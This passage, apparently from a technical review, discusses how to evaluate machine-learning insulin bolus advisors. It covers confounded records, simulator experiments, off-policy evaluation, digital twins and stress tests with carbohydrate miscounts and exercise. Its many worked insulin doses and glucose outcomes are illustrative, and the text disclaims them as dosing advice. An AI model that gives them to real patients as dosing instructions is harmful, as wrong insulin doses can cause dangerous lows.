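The Q-learning advisor of Logé and colleagues caused no lows in any of the three simulated adults. This suggests that it avoided lows better than the tuned standard formula in adults 1 and 3, whom the formula left low 7% to 8% of the time. The result doesn't show which was safer for adult 2, because the formula caused no lows there either. The advisor kept adult 2 between 70 and 112.5 mg/dL for 58% of the time, compared with 53% for the formula, so it may have left slightly less room for error.

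The same problem affects the comparison with announced meals in Ahmad and colleagues' study. Both arms used a pump that reduced insulin delivery when too much insulin was already active, and both had almost no lows. The pump may have compensated for doses that would have caused lows in someone who injects insulin.

A small calculation shows how an easy scenario hides a dangerous setting. The person in the earlier example needs a carbohydrate ratio of 10 and starts a 60 g meal at 110 mg/dL. Suppose one advisor uses a ratio of 10 and another has drifted to 9:

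| Carbohydrate entered | Glucose with a ratio of 10 | Glucose with a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g (correct) | 110 mg/dL | 80 mg/dL |
| 66 g (6 g too much) | 83 mg/dL | 50 mg/dL |

With exact carbohydrate counts, neither advisor causes a low, so the two would look equal in a table of time below 70 mg/dL. They differ when carbohydrates are overcounted by 6 g. The evaluator should therefore make the scenario harder, with larger miscounts or higher insulin sensitivity, until the comparator starts to cause lows, and run both advisors through the same conditions.

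## Testing on recorded data, and whether the model knows what insulin does

Testing on recorded data is the natural next step after simulation, because the data contains real carbohydrate miscounts, illnesses and sensor faults, and nobody has to inject an experimental dose. But a record shows only the result of the dose the person took. If the advisor would have recommended a different dose, an evaluator has to estimate its result using a model or an assumption, and either can be wrong.

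### How records can reverse the effect of insulin

People take more insulin for larger meals and when their glucose is high or rising, and automated pumps also give more when glucose rises. Large doses therefore tend to appear in the records just before high glucose, and a model trained on those records can wrongly predict that insulin raises glucose. This is called confounding, where whatever led to the dose also affects later glucose.

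Suppose the person in the earlier example, with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit and a correction factor of 45 mg/dL per unit, always takes a fifth less insulin than they need. They start each meal at 110 mg/dL:

| Carbohydrate | Insulin needed | Insulin taken | Glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 3 U | 2.4 U | 137 mg/dL |
| 60 g | 6 U | 4.8 U | 164 mg/dL |
| 90 g | 9 U | 7.2 U | 191 mg/dL |

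Across these meals, glucose ends about 11 mg/dL higher for each extra unit of insulin, even though each unit lowers it by 45 mg/dL. A model that forecasts glucose from the dose alone would fit the records perfectly but wrongly predict that more insulin raises glucose.

Adding carbohydrate to the model's inputs doesn't fix this. The person takes exactly 1 U for every 12.5 g, so the records can't show how much of the result came from the food and how much from the insulin. All four of these models fit the three meals exactly:

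| Effect of 1 U in the model | Effect of 1 g of carbohydrate | Dose the model would recommend for 60 g |
|---|---|---|
| −1 mg/dL | +0.98 mg/dL | 58.8 U |
| −20 mg/dL | +2.5 mg/dL | 7.5 U |
| −45 mg/dL (true) | +4.5 mg/dL | 6 U |
| −100 mg/dL | +8.9 mg/dL | 5.3 U |

The four models make identical forecasts for every recorded meal, so measures of forecast error can't distinguish them, even though one would recommend a dose nearly ten times too large.

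Records can separate the effect of insulin from the effect of food only if the dose sometimes varies for a reason unrelated to the meal. Real records contain some of this variation, for example when a person forgets a bolus or a clinician changes a setting. But unlogged meals make the two effects harder to separate. One participant in the OhioT1DM dataset logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals, according to *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023). When a meal isn't logged, the bolus is the only sign in the data that the person ate, and glucose usually rises after the bolus.

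### Changing the dose in a simulator

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured how badly confounding affects glucose forecasters. They simulated 100 virtual adults for 15 days each on the UVA/Padova simulator. A simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial automated insulin delivery system, controlled their insulin. They used data from 70 of the adults to train the forecasters, 10 to tune them and 20 to test them.

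On the last day, they picked four moments for each test patient and changed the insulin for the next four hours, keeping the history, meals and random numbers the same. They either multiplied the basal rate by a factor from 0 to 4, or added a bolus of up to three times the patient's average. This produced 80 episodes in which the simulator gave the true result of every option.

In the ordinary simulated data, insulin dose correlated positively with later glucose (0.45 for basal insulin and 0.46 for boluses). When the researchers themselves changed the doses, the correlations were −0.93 and −0.90. The physiology was the same in both cases, and only the reason for the dose differed.

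The forecasters had trained only on the ordinary data. Namazi and Shakeri checked whether each altered insulin plan moved the forecast in the right direction from the original plan's forecast. The table covers ARIMAX, a linear time-series model, and five neural networks. Its last two columns give results from a further test, in which each forecaster chose a bolus.

| Forecaster | Basal direction right at 4 hours | Bolus direction right at 1 hour | Bolus direction right at 4 hours | Chose the best bolus | Extra BGRI from its choices |
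|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 4.7% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 6% | 3.8 |
| GRU | 9.5% | 17.2% | 76.2% | 9% | 3.1 |
| iTransformer | 6.1% | 8.1% | 47.8% | 11% | 3.7 |
| PatchMLP | 5.9% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30% | 1.9 |
| AttenGluco | 5.5% | 25.3% | 61.7% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Glimmer* | 5.6% | 10.3% | 73.4% | 31% | 1.7 |
| One constant chosen in hindsight | | | | 47.5% | 1.2 |

Guessing would get the direction right about half the time, so scores of 5% to 10% for basal insulin mean that the forecasters had learned the effect in reverse. A seventh forecaster, DLinear, processes each signal separately, so insulin cannot change its glucose forecast. Its average error on the effect of a basal change was 52 mg/dL, compared with 87 to 141 mg/dL for the other six, so assuming that basal insulin does nothing would have been more accurate than using any of those six.

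The bolus results look much better at four hours, but at one hour the forecasters still mostly predicted the wrong direction. One of the 13 options added no insulin, so a forecaster can score about 8% at one hour even if it has learned nothing about boluses. At two hours, the scores were between 13% and 46%. An advisor that uses only the first hour or two of the forecast could therefore choose its dose from the part where the predicted effect of insulin is reversed.

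Namazi and Shakeri offer a possible reason why the results were worse for basal insulin. In the ordinary data, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, but in the experiment it lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. Each extra unit of bolus insulin was associated with a rise of 7.5 mg/dL in the ordinary data and lowered glucose by 3.3 mg/dL in the experiment, so the misleading association was smaller relative to the real effect. They caution that these associations don't establish a single cause or show that any of these designs can't learn the right effect.

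### From a forecast to a dose

In the further test, each forecaster picked the bolus with the lowest forecast BGRI over four hours, and the researchers compared its choice with the simulator's best option. ARIMAX got the direction of a bolus's effect right most often at four hours but almost never chose the best dose. Its early mistakes probably outweighed its later success, because the BGRI averages all four hours and ARIMAX's error on the effect of a bolus at one hour was 92 mg/dL.

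Glimmer*, which is PatchMLP trained with a different penalty for errors, did best. It still did worse than always choosing one option, which the researchers picked after seeing the test results. That option appears to be the largest, which adds three average boluses. The largest option was the simulator's best in 38 of the 80 episodes, the same 47.5%.

This should make an evaluator suspicious of the score as well as the forecasters. For somebody whose average bolus is 5 U, the winning rule adds 15 U regardless of the situation, which could kill them. Namazi and Shakeri note that the four-hour window may favour large doses, because it excludes later lows and does not penalise insulin that is still active. They say this needs further checking. The BGRI may also contribute, because it treats moderate lows and very high readings equally. The simulated boluses also had surprisingly little effect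 in the experiment, at 3.3 mg/dL per unit, compared with 45 for the person in the earlier example.

The researchers also tried capping the options at twice the average bolus. The best forecaster's choices then added 1.4 to the BGRI, compared with 0.8 for the best constant, so the poor choices did not come only from the most extreme doses.

Namazi and Shakeri state that their results are not dosing recommendations and do not show that Control-IQ gives too little insulin. The simulator's best option also depends on future meals, which no real advisor knows. The altered plans were fixed in advance, whereas a real automated pump would have cut the basal flow as glucose fell. The study is strong evidence that a forecaster can get the direction of insulin's effect wrong, but much weaker evidence about which dose is safe.

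The average also doesn't show the most worrying choices. Glimmer* added nothing in 39 of the 80 episodes and chose the largest bolus in 23. In one of those 23, the best choice was to keep the original plan. An evaluator should look at such cases one by one, because a single overdose of that size matters more than a small improvement in the average.

### Warnings of low glucose after a bolus

Recorded data is better suited to testing warnings, because the evaluator can check whether an alarm came before a low without knowing what another dose would have done. Namazi and Shakeri used records from four trials of automated pumps, with 132 test participants in groups spanning ages 2 to 79. They counted a low when three readings in a row were below 70 mg/dL. They set each forecaster's alarm threshold using data from other patients, aiming for two false alarms a day, and required at least 15 minutes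 of warning.

On average across eight forecasters and the four trials, the alarms caught 49.5% of the lows that began within 30 minutes after a bolus and 67.6% of other lows. They caught a smaller share of the post-bolus lows in all 32 combinations of forecaster and trial, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 19 of them. The difference was largest in children. Glimmer* caught 30% of post-bolus lows and 60% of others in children aged 6 to 13, and 23% and 53% in those aged 2 to 5.

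The other two trials are less informative. One had only 32 post-bolus lows, in 11 people. In the other, the pump automatically gives frequent small boluses, so "after a bolus" means something different.

Most of a bolus's effect comes after the 30-minute limit, so a low that begins within it mostly reflects earlier insulin or glucose that was already falling. In these cases, a person adds insulin shortly before a low, and the new dose makes it deeper. A low three hours after an oversized meal dose counts among the "others" unless another bolus came just before it.

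Average accuracy did not reveal the problem. In every trial, about 97% or more of each forecaster's one-hour-ahead predictions fell in the acceptable zones of an error grid.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the fault

Glucose changes slowly, so a model can forecast it fairly well by copying recent readings and ignoring insulin. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, showed this with data from 25 people, 13 from a University of Manchester study and 12 from OhioT1DM. They trained separate neural networks for each person and compared them with a rule that predicts no change from the last reading. At 60 and 120 minutes, the rule had a lower error than every network, although it cannot represent the effect of any treatment.

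Namazi and Shakeri found the opposite ranking, with the no-change rule least accurate at one hour. The difference may come from how the neural networks forecast. Ibrahim and colleagues' networks predict five minutes ahead and feed each prediction back in to make the next, so errors build up, while Namazi and Shakeri's predict the whole curve at once. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their finding may not apply to other designs. Whichever ranking holds, a low forecast error is not evidence that a model has learned what insulin does.

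Prendin and colleagues compared two almost equally accurate networks, both trained on six weeks of data from one OhioT1DM participant. They chose her because she recorded her meals and insulin most consistently. One network, the raw network, received glucose, insulin and carbohydrate as recorded. The other first passed insulin and carbohydrate through fixed curves that estimate how much of each has yet to act. On ten days of later data, the errors in predicting glucose one hour ahead were 33.2 mg/dL for the raw network and 33.5 mg/dL for the other, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the raw network.

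The researchers then used SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to the forecasts. The method comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings according to what each player adds to every possible group of teammates. For a simple linear model, the formula is:

Contribution of an input = its coefficient × (its value − its average value)

If a linear model's coefficient for insulin is −20 mg/dL per unit and the average dose is 1 U, a dose of 5 U contributes −20 × (5 − 1) = −80 mg/dL to the forecast. A positive contribution from a large dose would mean that the model treats insulin as raising glucose.

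The raw network did this at both 30 and 60 minutes. At 30 minutes, carbohydrate also sometimes lowered its forecast. In the network with the curves, insulin and carbohydrate both moved the forecast in the right direction.

This is a useful warning from a case study of one person and two networks. SHAP describes the model and cannot establish causes in the body. Prendin and colleagues give the example of exercise, which lowers glucose. If exercise often follows meals and the model doesn't account for it, carbohydrate may appear to have little effect or even to lower glucose. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, adds that SHAP results can depend on time lags and on correlations between inputs. Insulin and carbohydrate are strongly correlated, so SHAP may have difficulty separating their contributions.

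An evaluator who can run the model can test its response to insulin more directly by changing only the dose and seeing how the forecast changes. This shows the direction and size of the effect, and the evaluator can compare the size with the patient's correction factor.

### Building the right direction into the model

One remedy is to stop the model from learning the effect in reverse. Cai and colleagues do this in the forecasting advisor described earlier, which uses a Gaussian process. Its forecast for each 15-minute step is the sum of a straight-line part and a flexible part that adapts to past data. The effect of one more unit of insulin is therefore:

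Effect of insulin = slope of the straight line + slope of the flexible part

Cai and colleagues calculate a limit on how steep the flexible part can be. During training, they require the straight line to fall with insulin more steeply than that limit, so more insulin always lowers the forecast. They apply the same rule in reverse to carbohydrate, which must always raise the forecast.

An ordinary Gaussian process made physiologically sound predictions 67.8% of the time on hospital records from people with type 1 diabetes, while the constrained version did so nearly 100% of the time. In examples from those records, the ordinary version adjusted doses in the wrong direction.

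The constraint fixes the direction of the effect but not its size. All four models in the earlier table satisfy it, including the one that would recommend 58.8 U for a 60 g meal. If a person's doses always follow their carbohydrate intake, the data can't rule that model out, and the advisor's safety depends on its other limits, such as the 20 U maximum.

The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how much the size can be off. They added a penalty during training whenever more insulin on board raised the forecast or more carbohydrate on board lowered it. They also tried masking, which hides some glucose readings during training so that the network has to rely more on insulin and food. Then they gave each network extra insulin and measured how its two-hour forecast changed:

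| Network | Manchester, change per unit | OhioT1DM, change per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −2.0 mg/dL | −0.5 mg/dL |
| Masking only | +0.1 mg/dL | +1.7 mg/dL |
| Masking and penalty | −5.2 mg/dL | −3.4 mg/dL |
| Penalty only | −7.1 mg/dL | −7.3 mg/dL |

The penalty corrected the direction of the predicted effect on average, while masking alone made it worse. But the predicted effects are small. The Manchester participants' own correction factors averaged 32 mg/dL per unit. About half of a dose has acted after two hours under the insulin curve that Ibrahim and colleagues assume, so a fall of about 16 mg/dL per unit would be reasonable. The network with both masking and the penalty predicted a third of that. An advisor that relied on it to correct high glucose would recommend roughly three times as much insulin as needed. Ibrahim and colleagues say that their test checks only the direction,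 and they describe it as a preliminary screen.

Cai and colleagues also tested their whole advisor on ten virtual adults in four-day simulations. The standard calculator chose the boluses for the first two days, which supplied the training data, and the researchers compared the advisor with the calculator over the last two. The carbohydrate counts were wrong by up to 30% in either direction.

| Scenario | Below 70 mg/dL, calculator → advisor | 70 to 180 mg/dL, calculator → advisor |
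|---|---|---|
| Correct basal insulin | 0.0% → 0.0% | 85.9% → 90.1% |
| One skipped lunch and one extra meal | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.1% → 89.8% |
| Basal insulin 20% too low | 0.0% → 0.0% | 71.7% → 84.7% |
| Basal insulin 10% too high | 0.5% → 0.3% | 89.8% → 89.4% |

These are medians. The advisor reduced highs in the first three scenarios, most of all when basal insulin was too low and the advisor compensated with larger boluses. When basal insulin was too high, time above 180 mg/dL rose from 9.2% to 10.6%, which could be chance. The test provides little evidence about lows, which were common enough to compare only when basal insulin was too high. In that scenario, the improvement from 0.5% to 0.3% could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

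The comparison also favoured the advisor in two ways. First, the standard calculator aimed for 140 mg/dL. For someone with a correction factor of 45, that means 0.7 U less at each meal than with a target of 110, which would account for some of the calculator's extra highs. Second, each meal was nearly the same size every day, with a standard deviation of 3 or 4 g. Staying close to the previous dose for the same meal is an advantage then, but it can cause an overdose when meal sizes vary.

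### Agreement with clinicians

Cai and colleagues tested their advisor on the records of 40 people with type 1 diabetes at a hospital in Beijing, where clinicians had chosen the doses. For each patient, the advisor learned from the first two days of records and then recommended a dose at each later meal. The recommendations were not used in treatment. Of the 504 bolus recommendations, 65.1% were within 20% of the clinician's dose and 28.0% were identical to it. The average difference was 1.24 U.

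This result is somewhat reassuring, because an advisor with a gross fault would probably disagree with clinicians much more. But it can't show who was right when they disagreed, because the recorded glucose followed the clinician's dose. The record doesn't show what the advisor's dose would have done for any of the 176 recommendations that differed by more than 20%. Both may also have been wrong when they agreed, since clinicians in a hospital are often still searching for the right dose, and these patients had an average HbA1c of 9.3%.

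The 20% margin is also wide. For a 6 U dose it allows a difference of 1.2 U, which changes glucose by 54 mg/dL for the person in the example. An advisor that always recommended 20% more than the right dose would score perfectly against clinicians who always chose the right dose, but it would take this person from 110 to 56 mg/dL at every 60 g meal.

This advisor's design makes agreement even easier, because its penalty and 3 U limit keep each dose close to the previous one for the same meal, which in the replay was presumably the clinician's. The hospital also served meals of similar size at similar times, so clinicians had less reason to change doses from day to day. Without a comparison with the simplest rule, repeating yesterday's dose, nobody can tell how much of the 65.1% reflects skill.

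Beauchamp and colleagues used a similar score in 2021, measuring how close their networks came to the boluses OhioT1DM participants had taken. For meal boluses, one network's average error was 0.73 U, compared with 2.21 U for a rule that always gave the person's average dose for that time of day. The network also receives the glucose level the person later reached, so the score measures how well it can work out which dose led to a known result. That is harder than copying a habit. But most of the doses came from a pump's calculator, which works from the carbohydrate entered, so a network could get close largely by learning each person's carbohydrate ratio. Beauchamp and colleagues argue that it has to learn more than that, because the settings vary and people sometimes override the calculator.

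An evaluator can learn more from the disagreements by sorting them by the glucose level that followed. Suppose the clinician gave 6 U, glucose fell to 65 mg/dL, and the advisor had recommended 7.5 U. Insulin lowers glucose, so the larger dose would almost certainly have made the low worse, and the evaluator can count this case against the advisor without estimating by how much. If the advisor had recommended 5 U, the case would count in its favour. If glucose ended at 130 mg/dL and the advisor had recommended more insulin, the evaluator can't judge the recommendation without estimating how much further glucose would have fallen. Sorting still identifies the recommendations that matter most for safety, which the overall rate of agreement does not show.

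### Replaying a recorded day

Replay simulation estimates what would have happened if a person had taken a different dose. The evaluator fits a physiological model to a stretch of that person's recorded glucose, insulin and meals, then reruns the stretch with the new dose. The model's equations specify that insulin lowers glucose, so the model can't learn the opposite from the data. In *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, the researchers replayed one participant's day with either the lunch or the lunch bolus changed to 50% or 150% of the recorded amount. Glucose moved in the expected direction, and the differences had almost disappeared after dinner.

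Prendin and colleagues used a replay tool called ReplayBG to test their two networks as advisors. Two hours after a meal, if glucose was above 180 mg/dL, the software tried a range of correction boluses in the network and chose the one with the lowest cost:

Cost = (forecast glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose²

The raw network never recommended insulin, because it predicted that insulin would only raise high glucose further. The other network recommended one correction in the typical case. Its 30-minute version raised median time in range from 60.9% to 80.7%, with no time below 70 mg/dL in the typical case.

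The raw network's fault looks harmless here only because the software never ran when glucose was low. If the forecast had been 80 mg/dL, below the target of 120, a model that predicts insulin raises glucose could have recommended insulin to reach the target.

The test was also unlikely to include lows. It used only five eight-hour periods, all from one person, and required that she ate nothing more and took no correction dose during them. People usually eat when they go low, so this rule tends to exclude the periods in which extra insulin would have been most dangerous.

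Replay assumes that the fitted model would still describe the person if the dose had been different. A recording error can make that assumption false. Suppose the person in the example enters 60 g but eats 72 g, takes 6 U, and ends at 164 mg/dL. With 60 g as the input, the model's prediction is 54 mg/dL too low. Fitting can remove this error by reducing the estimate of insulin's effect from 45 to 36 mg/dL per unit. The replay then matches the record exactly, but it gives 270 ÷ 36 = 7.5 U as the best dose. At the next meal that really contains 60 g, 7.5 U would take glucose to about 43 mg/dL.

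Replay also keeps everything the person did that day, including snacks. Suppose they ate 15 g of carbohydrate to treat a low. If a smaller dose would have prevented the low, the replay of that dose still includes the snack, so the smaller dose appears to cause a high. In the replay of a larger dose, the person eats only what they ate that day, although in reality they might have eaten more.

### Digital twins

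A digital twin is a model of one person that the user can keep, update and run to simulate the future as well as replay the past. The model may consist of physiological equations or, as in the work of Ibrahim and colleagues, a neural network. A twin that has matched past glucose may still respond wrongly to a new treatment, so testing doses on it assumes that it responds as the person would.

Kovatchev and colleagues tested twins in people who used automated insulin delivery. According to *From narratives to numbers and back*, participants could try out changes to their basal and bolus settings on their own twins before making them, and their time in range rose significantly. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the study as a six-month randomised trial in which HbA1c also improved. This is better evidence than any replay, because it measured what happened when people used the settings. It supports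 using twins to adjust settings on a pump that can correct a poor choice within minutes, but it doesn't show that a twin can predict the effect of a single large injection accurately enough to judge its safety.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under one dosing rule to estimate how a new rule would perform. Its basic form needs no model of the body. According to *Insulin4RL* (2026), which provides a dataset on insulin in intensive care, this method has become the standard way to assess reinforcement learning in health care because trials are scarce.

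A common version, importance weighting, gives more weight to the recorded doses that the new rule would also have chosen:

Weight = chance that the new rule gives this dose ÷ chance that the person took it

Suppose a person's records contain 100 dinners of 60 g, all with a starting glucose of 110 mg/dL. The person took 6 U at 90 of them and 5 U at 10. Glucose fell below 70 mg/dL after 18 of the 6 U dinners and none of the 5 U dinners. A new advisor would always recommend 5 U. The 5 U dinners get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 and the 6 U dinners get 0, so the estimated rate of lows for the new advisor is zero, compared with 20% for 6 U.

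That zero comes from only ten dinners. By the rule given earlier, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ 10 = 30%, which is worse than the rate for 6 U. If the advisor had recommended 4 U, the rate could not be estimated because no dinners would match.

The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the dose and the result. Suppose the person took 5 U only on evenings when they planned to have dessert later, and never logged the dessert. The dessert would have prevented lows, but after weighting, the smaller dose would appear to have prevented them.

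These two requirements conflict for a bolus advisor. People who always follow a standard calculator take one dose in each situation, so their records contain no alternatives to compare. The alternatives come mainly from people who override the calculator, often for reasons the software doesn't record, such as a planned walk or a feeling that glucose is dropping. The most useful records would come from a study that varied doses at random within a safe range, but such a study would itself be an experiment on people.

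Long sequences make the problem much worse, because the weights multiply. If the recorded dose matches the new rule at half of all meals, all 21 meals in a week will match only about once in two million weeks. An evaluator can avoid this by judging each meal on the five hours that follow. That works for an advisor that chooses each dose separately, but it misses gradual drift in an advisor that changes its settings from week to week.

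How researchers prepare the data can also change the results. *Insulin4RL* shows that different assumptions about timing led to different dosing rules from the same intensive-care records. It also warns that conclusions about such software depend heavily on how researchers design the evaluation. When insulin records are divided into one-hour steps, a dose and the glucose reading that prompted it can fall in the same step, which hides their order.

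Some developers who intend their methods to learn from records therefore test them in a simulator. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) designed a dosing method called PAINT to learn from patients' records, with each patient marking the glucose levels they prefer. In simulation, PAINT reduced glucose risk by 15% compared with a commercial system. The researchers could observe the result of every dose it chose, but only in virtual patients.

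## Unfamiliar patients, wrong inputs and limits on the dose

Recorded data contains only the mistakes people made, and few of the rare combinations that cause the worst lows. An evaluator can create these cases on purpose in a simulator by giving the advisor wrong inputs and patients it was not trained on. The same tests show whether the advisor's safeguards stop a bad dose before anyone injects it.

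### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

Kwon and colleagues tested eight "safe" reinforcement-learning algorithms. Ordinary reinforcement learning only maximises a reward. These algorithms also try to keep a separate measure of harm, the cost, under a limit:

Maximise the expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

"Expected" means averaged over the training runs, so the limit doesn't cover patients who were not in them. The limit also depends on how the designer defines the cost. Here, leaving aside the terms for how fast glucose is changing, a reading of 40 mg/dL scores 9.4 points and a reading of 311 scores 8.6, so the cost shares the BGRI's main weakness.

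The researchers used simglucose's 30 virtual patients, ten in each age group. They made the type 1 patients' glucose harder to control by doubling the speed of carbohydrate absorption and cutting insulin sensitivity by a fifth. They trained the software on one patient in each age group, then tested it on that patient and the other nine without further training.

On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met the targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index (BGRI) below 5. On the other patients, none of them met either target. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, with the largest drop from 88.1% to 75.4%, and their risk index rose by 1.6 to 2.8. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept its training patients in range only 37% of the time, so its time in range had little room to fall. These figures appear to pool type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

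A likely cause is that the software has no measure of how a new patient responds to insulin. Its 14 inputs include glucose, insulin on board and the time and size of the next scheduled meal, but not the patient's carbohydrate ratio or correction factor. If it has learned from one patient that 2 U lowers glucose from 200 to 110 mg/dL, the same dose would lower it to 20 mg/dL in a patient twice as sensitive to insulin.

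The gap would probably be smaller for software trained on many patients. Kwon and colleagues trained on one because data on individual patients is often scarce. Their result is a reason to test every advisor on new patients, but it doesn't predict how much worse a commercial product would perform on them. An evaluator could measure how the gap changes with the number of training patients by training the same software on 1, 10 and 50 virtual patients, testing each version on the same unseen group, and reporting results for every patient.

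### How wrong the carbohydrate figure can be

Carbohydrate is the input people most obviously get wrong. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* cites a study in which 82% of adults with diabetes overestimated the carbohydrate in foods they often ate, by 40% on average. The person in the earlier examples has a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit and a correction factor of 45 mg/dL per unit. If they overestimated a 60 g meal by 40%, they would enter 84 g and take 2.4 U too much, enough to lower their glucose by 108 mg/dL. People also take a full dose and then leave part of the meal, which has the same effect.

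Software that estimates carbohydrate from a photograph can reduce these errors. *AIDCare*, published in October 2026, puts the average error of current methods at 14% to 25% on benchmark datasets. Errors are larger on real meals. *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes* cites a test on canteen meals of SNAQ, a commercial app that uses a phone's depth-sensing camera. The app's average error was 44.3%, compared with 71.0% for people with type 1 diabetes who estimated the carbohydrate in the same meals.

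The table shows what errors of these sizes would do at a 60 g meal:

| Source of the estimate | Average error | Error in the dose | Change in glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo software, benchmark datasets | 14% to 25% | 0.8 to 1.5 U | 38 to 68 mg/dL |
| SNAQ, canteen meals | 44.3% | 2.7 U | 120 mg/dL |
| People with type 1 diabetes, same canteen meals | 71.0% | 4.3 U | 192 mg/dL |

The errors can go in either direction, and the conversion is rough because a large percentage error on a small snack may be only a few grams. Even so, errors of 10% are an easy test for an advisor. Cai and colleagues put most patients' errors at 20% to 40% and used errors of up to 30% in their simulations.

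General chatbots can also estimate carbohydrate from photographs. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* compares ChatGPT-5 with an app that identifies the food and calculates its carbohydrate from a database, using dietitians' figures as the reference. Such a comparison measures errors in grams of carbohydrate, but a chatbot that also recommends the insulin dose can make further errors, such as using the wrong ratio or ignoring insulin on board. An evaluator can test for these with cases that have a known answer, like the 7 U dose worked out at the start, asking each one many times in different words. Some cases should leave out recent insulin doses to check that the chatbot asks for them, because a dose that ignores 3 U of insulin on board could lower glucose by 135 mg/dL more than intended.

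A more accurate carbohydrate estimate can also cause an overdose at first if the person's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio compensates for their usual undercount. Someone who enters 42 g for a 60 g meal needs a ratio of 7 g per unit to get the correct 6 U. If they start using an app that correctly reports 60 g, the calculator recommends 60 ÷ 7 = 8.6 U, and the extra 2.6 U lowers glucose by about 116 mg/dL. An evaluator should therefore test what happens when the source of the carbohydrate estimate changes partway through a simulation.

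### Other errors to introduce

The next table lists further tests for the same person, who eats 60 g, needs 6 U and should end at 110 mg/dL. The last column shows how far from 110 mg/dL the formula predicts glucose would end. Insulin on board declines linearly over four hours.

| Test | Size | Effect on glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose taken but not recorded | 6 U, two hours before a correction at 200 mg/dL | 90 mg/dL too low |
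| Dose recorded twice | 6 U, two hours before another 60 g meal | 135 mg/dL too high |
| Dose forgotten | 6 U | 270 mg/dL too high |
| Late dose | An hour after eating, with glucose at 200 mg/dL | 90 mg/dL too low |
| False low reading | 30 mg/dL below the true value | 30 mg/dL too high |
| Exercise | Insulin acts 20% more strongly | 54 mg/dL too low |
| Illness | Insulin acts 20% more weakly | 54 mg/dL too high |
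| Fatty meal | After an hour, 40% of the insulin has acted but only 20% of the carbohydrate has arrived | 54 mg/dL too low at that point |

Apart from the false low reading, these sizes are illustrative. An evaluator should replace them with figures from the records of the people who will use the product.

The late dose lowers glucose because the formula counts part of the meal twice. An hour after the meal, the food has raised glucose from 110 to 200 mg/dL. The calculator gives 6 U for the carbohydrate and another 2 U to correct the rise, although the 6 U already covers it.

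A false low immediately reduces the recommended dose, which is fairly harmless. The recovery is more dangerous if the advisor follows the glucose trend, because a 30 mg/dL error that disappears over 15 minutes looks like a rise of 2 mg/dL a minute. Users seldom change a recommended dose, so they are unlikely to catch the error. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 86% of the doses that the typical participant took unchanged were calculated using the CGM value and trend.

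Exercise is a common cause of lows. *GlucoseGo* (Russon, Allen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,430 exercise sessions, typically half an hour long, by 834 people with type 1 diabetes. Glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 9.4% of the sessions, even though people could eat beforehand to prevent it. Three facts known at the start (the glucose level, whether it was falling, and how long the session would last) predicted these lows nearly as well as a model with 406 variables. An evaluator can use these facts to design hard cases, such as an hour-long run that starts with glucose low and falling.

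The simple model would still give many false warnings. It identified 77% of the sessions with a low and 78% of those without one. Because lows are uncommon, only about one warning in four would be followed by a low during the session. The study also didn't count lows after exercise ended, so tests of an advisor should cover the next several hours too.

Errors should also be tested in combination. Overcounting carbohydrate by 12 g would bring this person to 56 mg/dL, and so would exercise that makes insulin 20% stronger. With both at once, the formula gives an impossible glucose level below zero, so the body's defences and emergency carbohydrate would have to offset a very large fall in glucose.

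For a learning advisor, the simulation should continue after the error ends. Suppose a person forgets to inject a 6 U dose that the software has recorded. Glucose gets no lower than 380 mg/dL, and the software calculates that the meal needed 12 U. A 20% limit on changes keeps the new carbohydrate ratio at 8 g/U, but the next 60 g meal still gets 7.5 U, which brings glucose to about 43 mg/dL. Illness can cause the same problem more slowly, because the advisor raises doses during the illness and the person then gets too much insulin after recovering. A test that stops on the last day of the illness would not detect these overdoses.

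### How pump software handled wrong inputs

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) tested several of these errors in a simulator. The software adjusts a pump's basal insulin every three minutes, while a standard calculator sets the meal boluses. The results therefore show how well a pump can compensate for a bad bolus, but not how well software would choose boluses.

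Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of records, so the software doesn't try out doses on the patient while it learns. In a test on 30 virtual patients, the records covered about 208 days per patient on a PID controller, a conventional method that responds to how far glucose is from target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The best learned controller, TD3-BC, kept glucose in range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for PID, and reduced time below 70 mg/dL from 0.4% to 0.2%.

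| Error | Size | Result for TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimated carbohydrate | 20% or 40% on average | No significant rise in time below 70 mg/dL, and 0.6 points less than PID at the 40% level |
| Irregular meals | Standard deviation of 30 or 60 minutes | Time in range at least 3.7 points above PID |
| False lows | Up to 30 mg/dL for up to 30 minutes, once or twice a day | Time in range at least 5.9 points above PID |
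| Missing readings | Up to 30 minutes, once or twice a day | Time in range fell by 7.3 points but stayed above PID |

These results are encouraging for pumps, but people who inject insulin have no basal flow to reduce. Each controller also ran on the same virtual patient it was trained on, so the study doesn't test unfamiliar patients, whereas Kwon and colleagues did.

Overestimating carbohydrate increased time in range for both controllers because the larger boluses reduced the peaks after meals. However, Emerson and colleagues note that the extra insulin also makes lows more likely.

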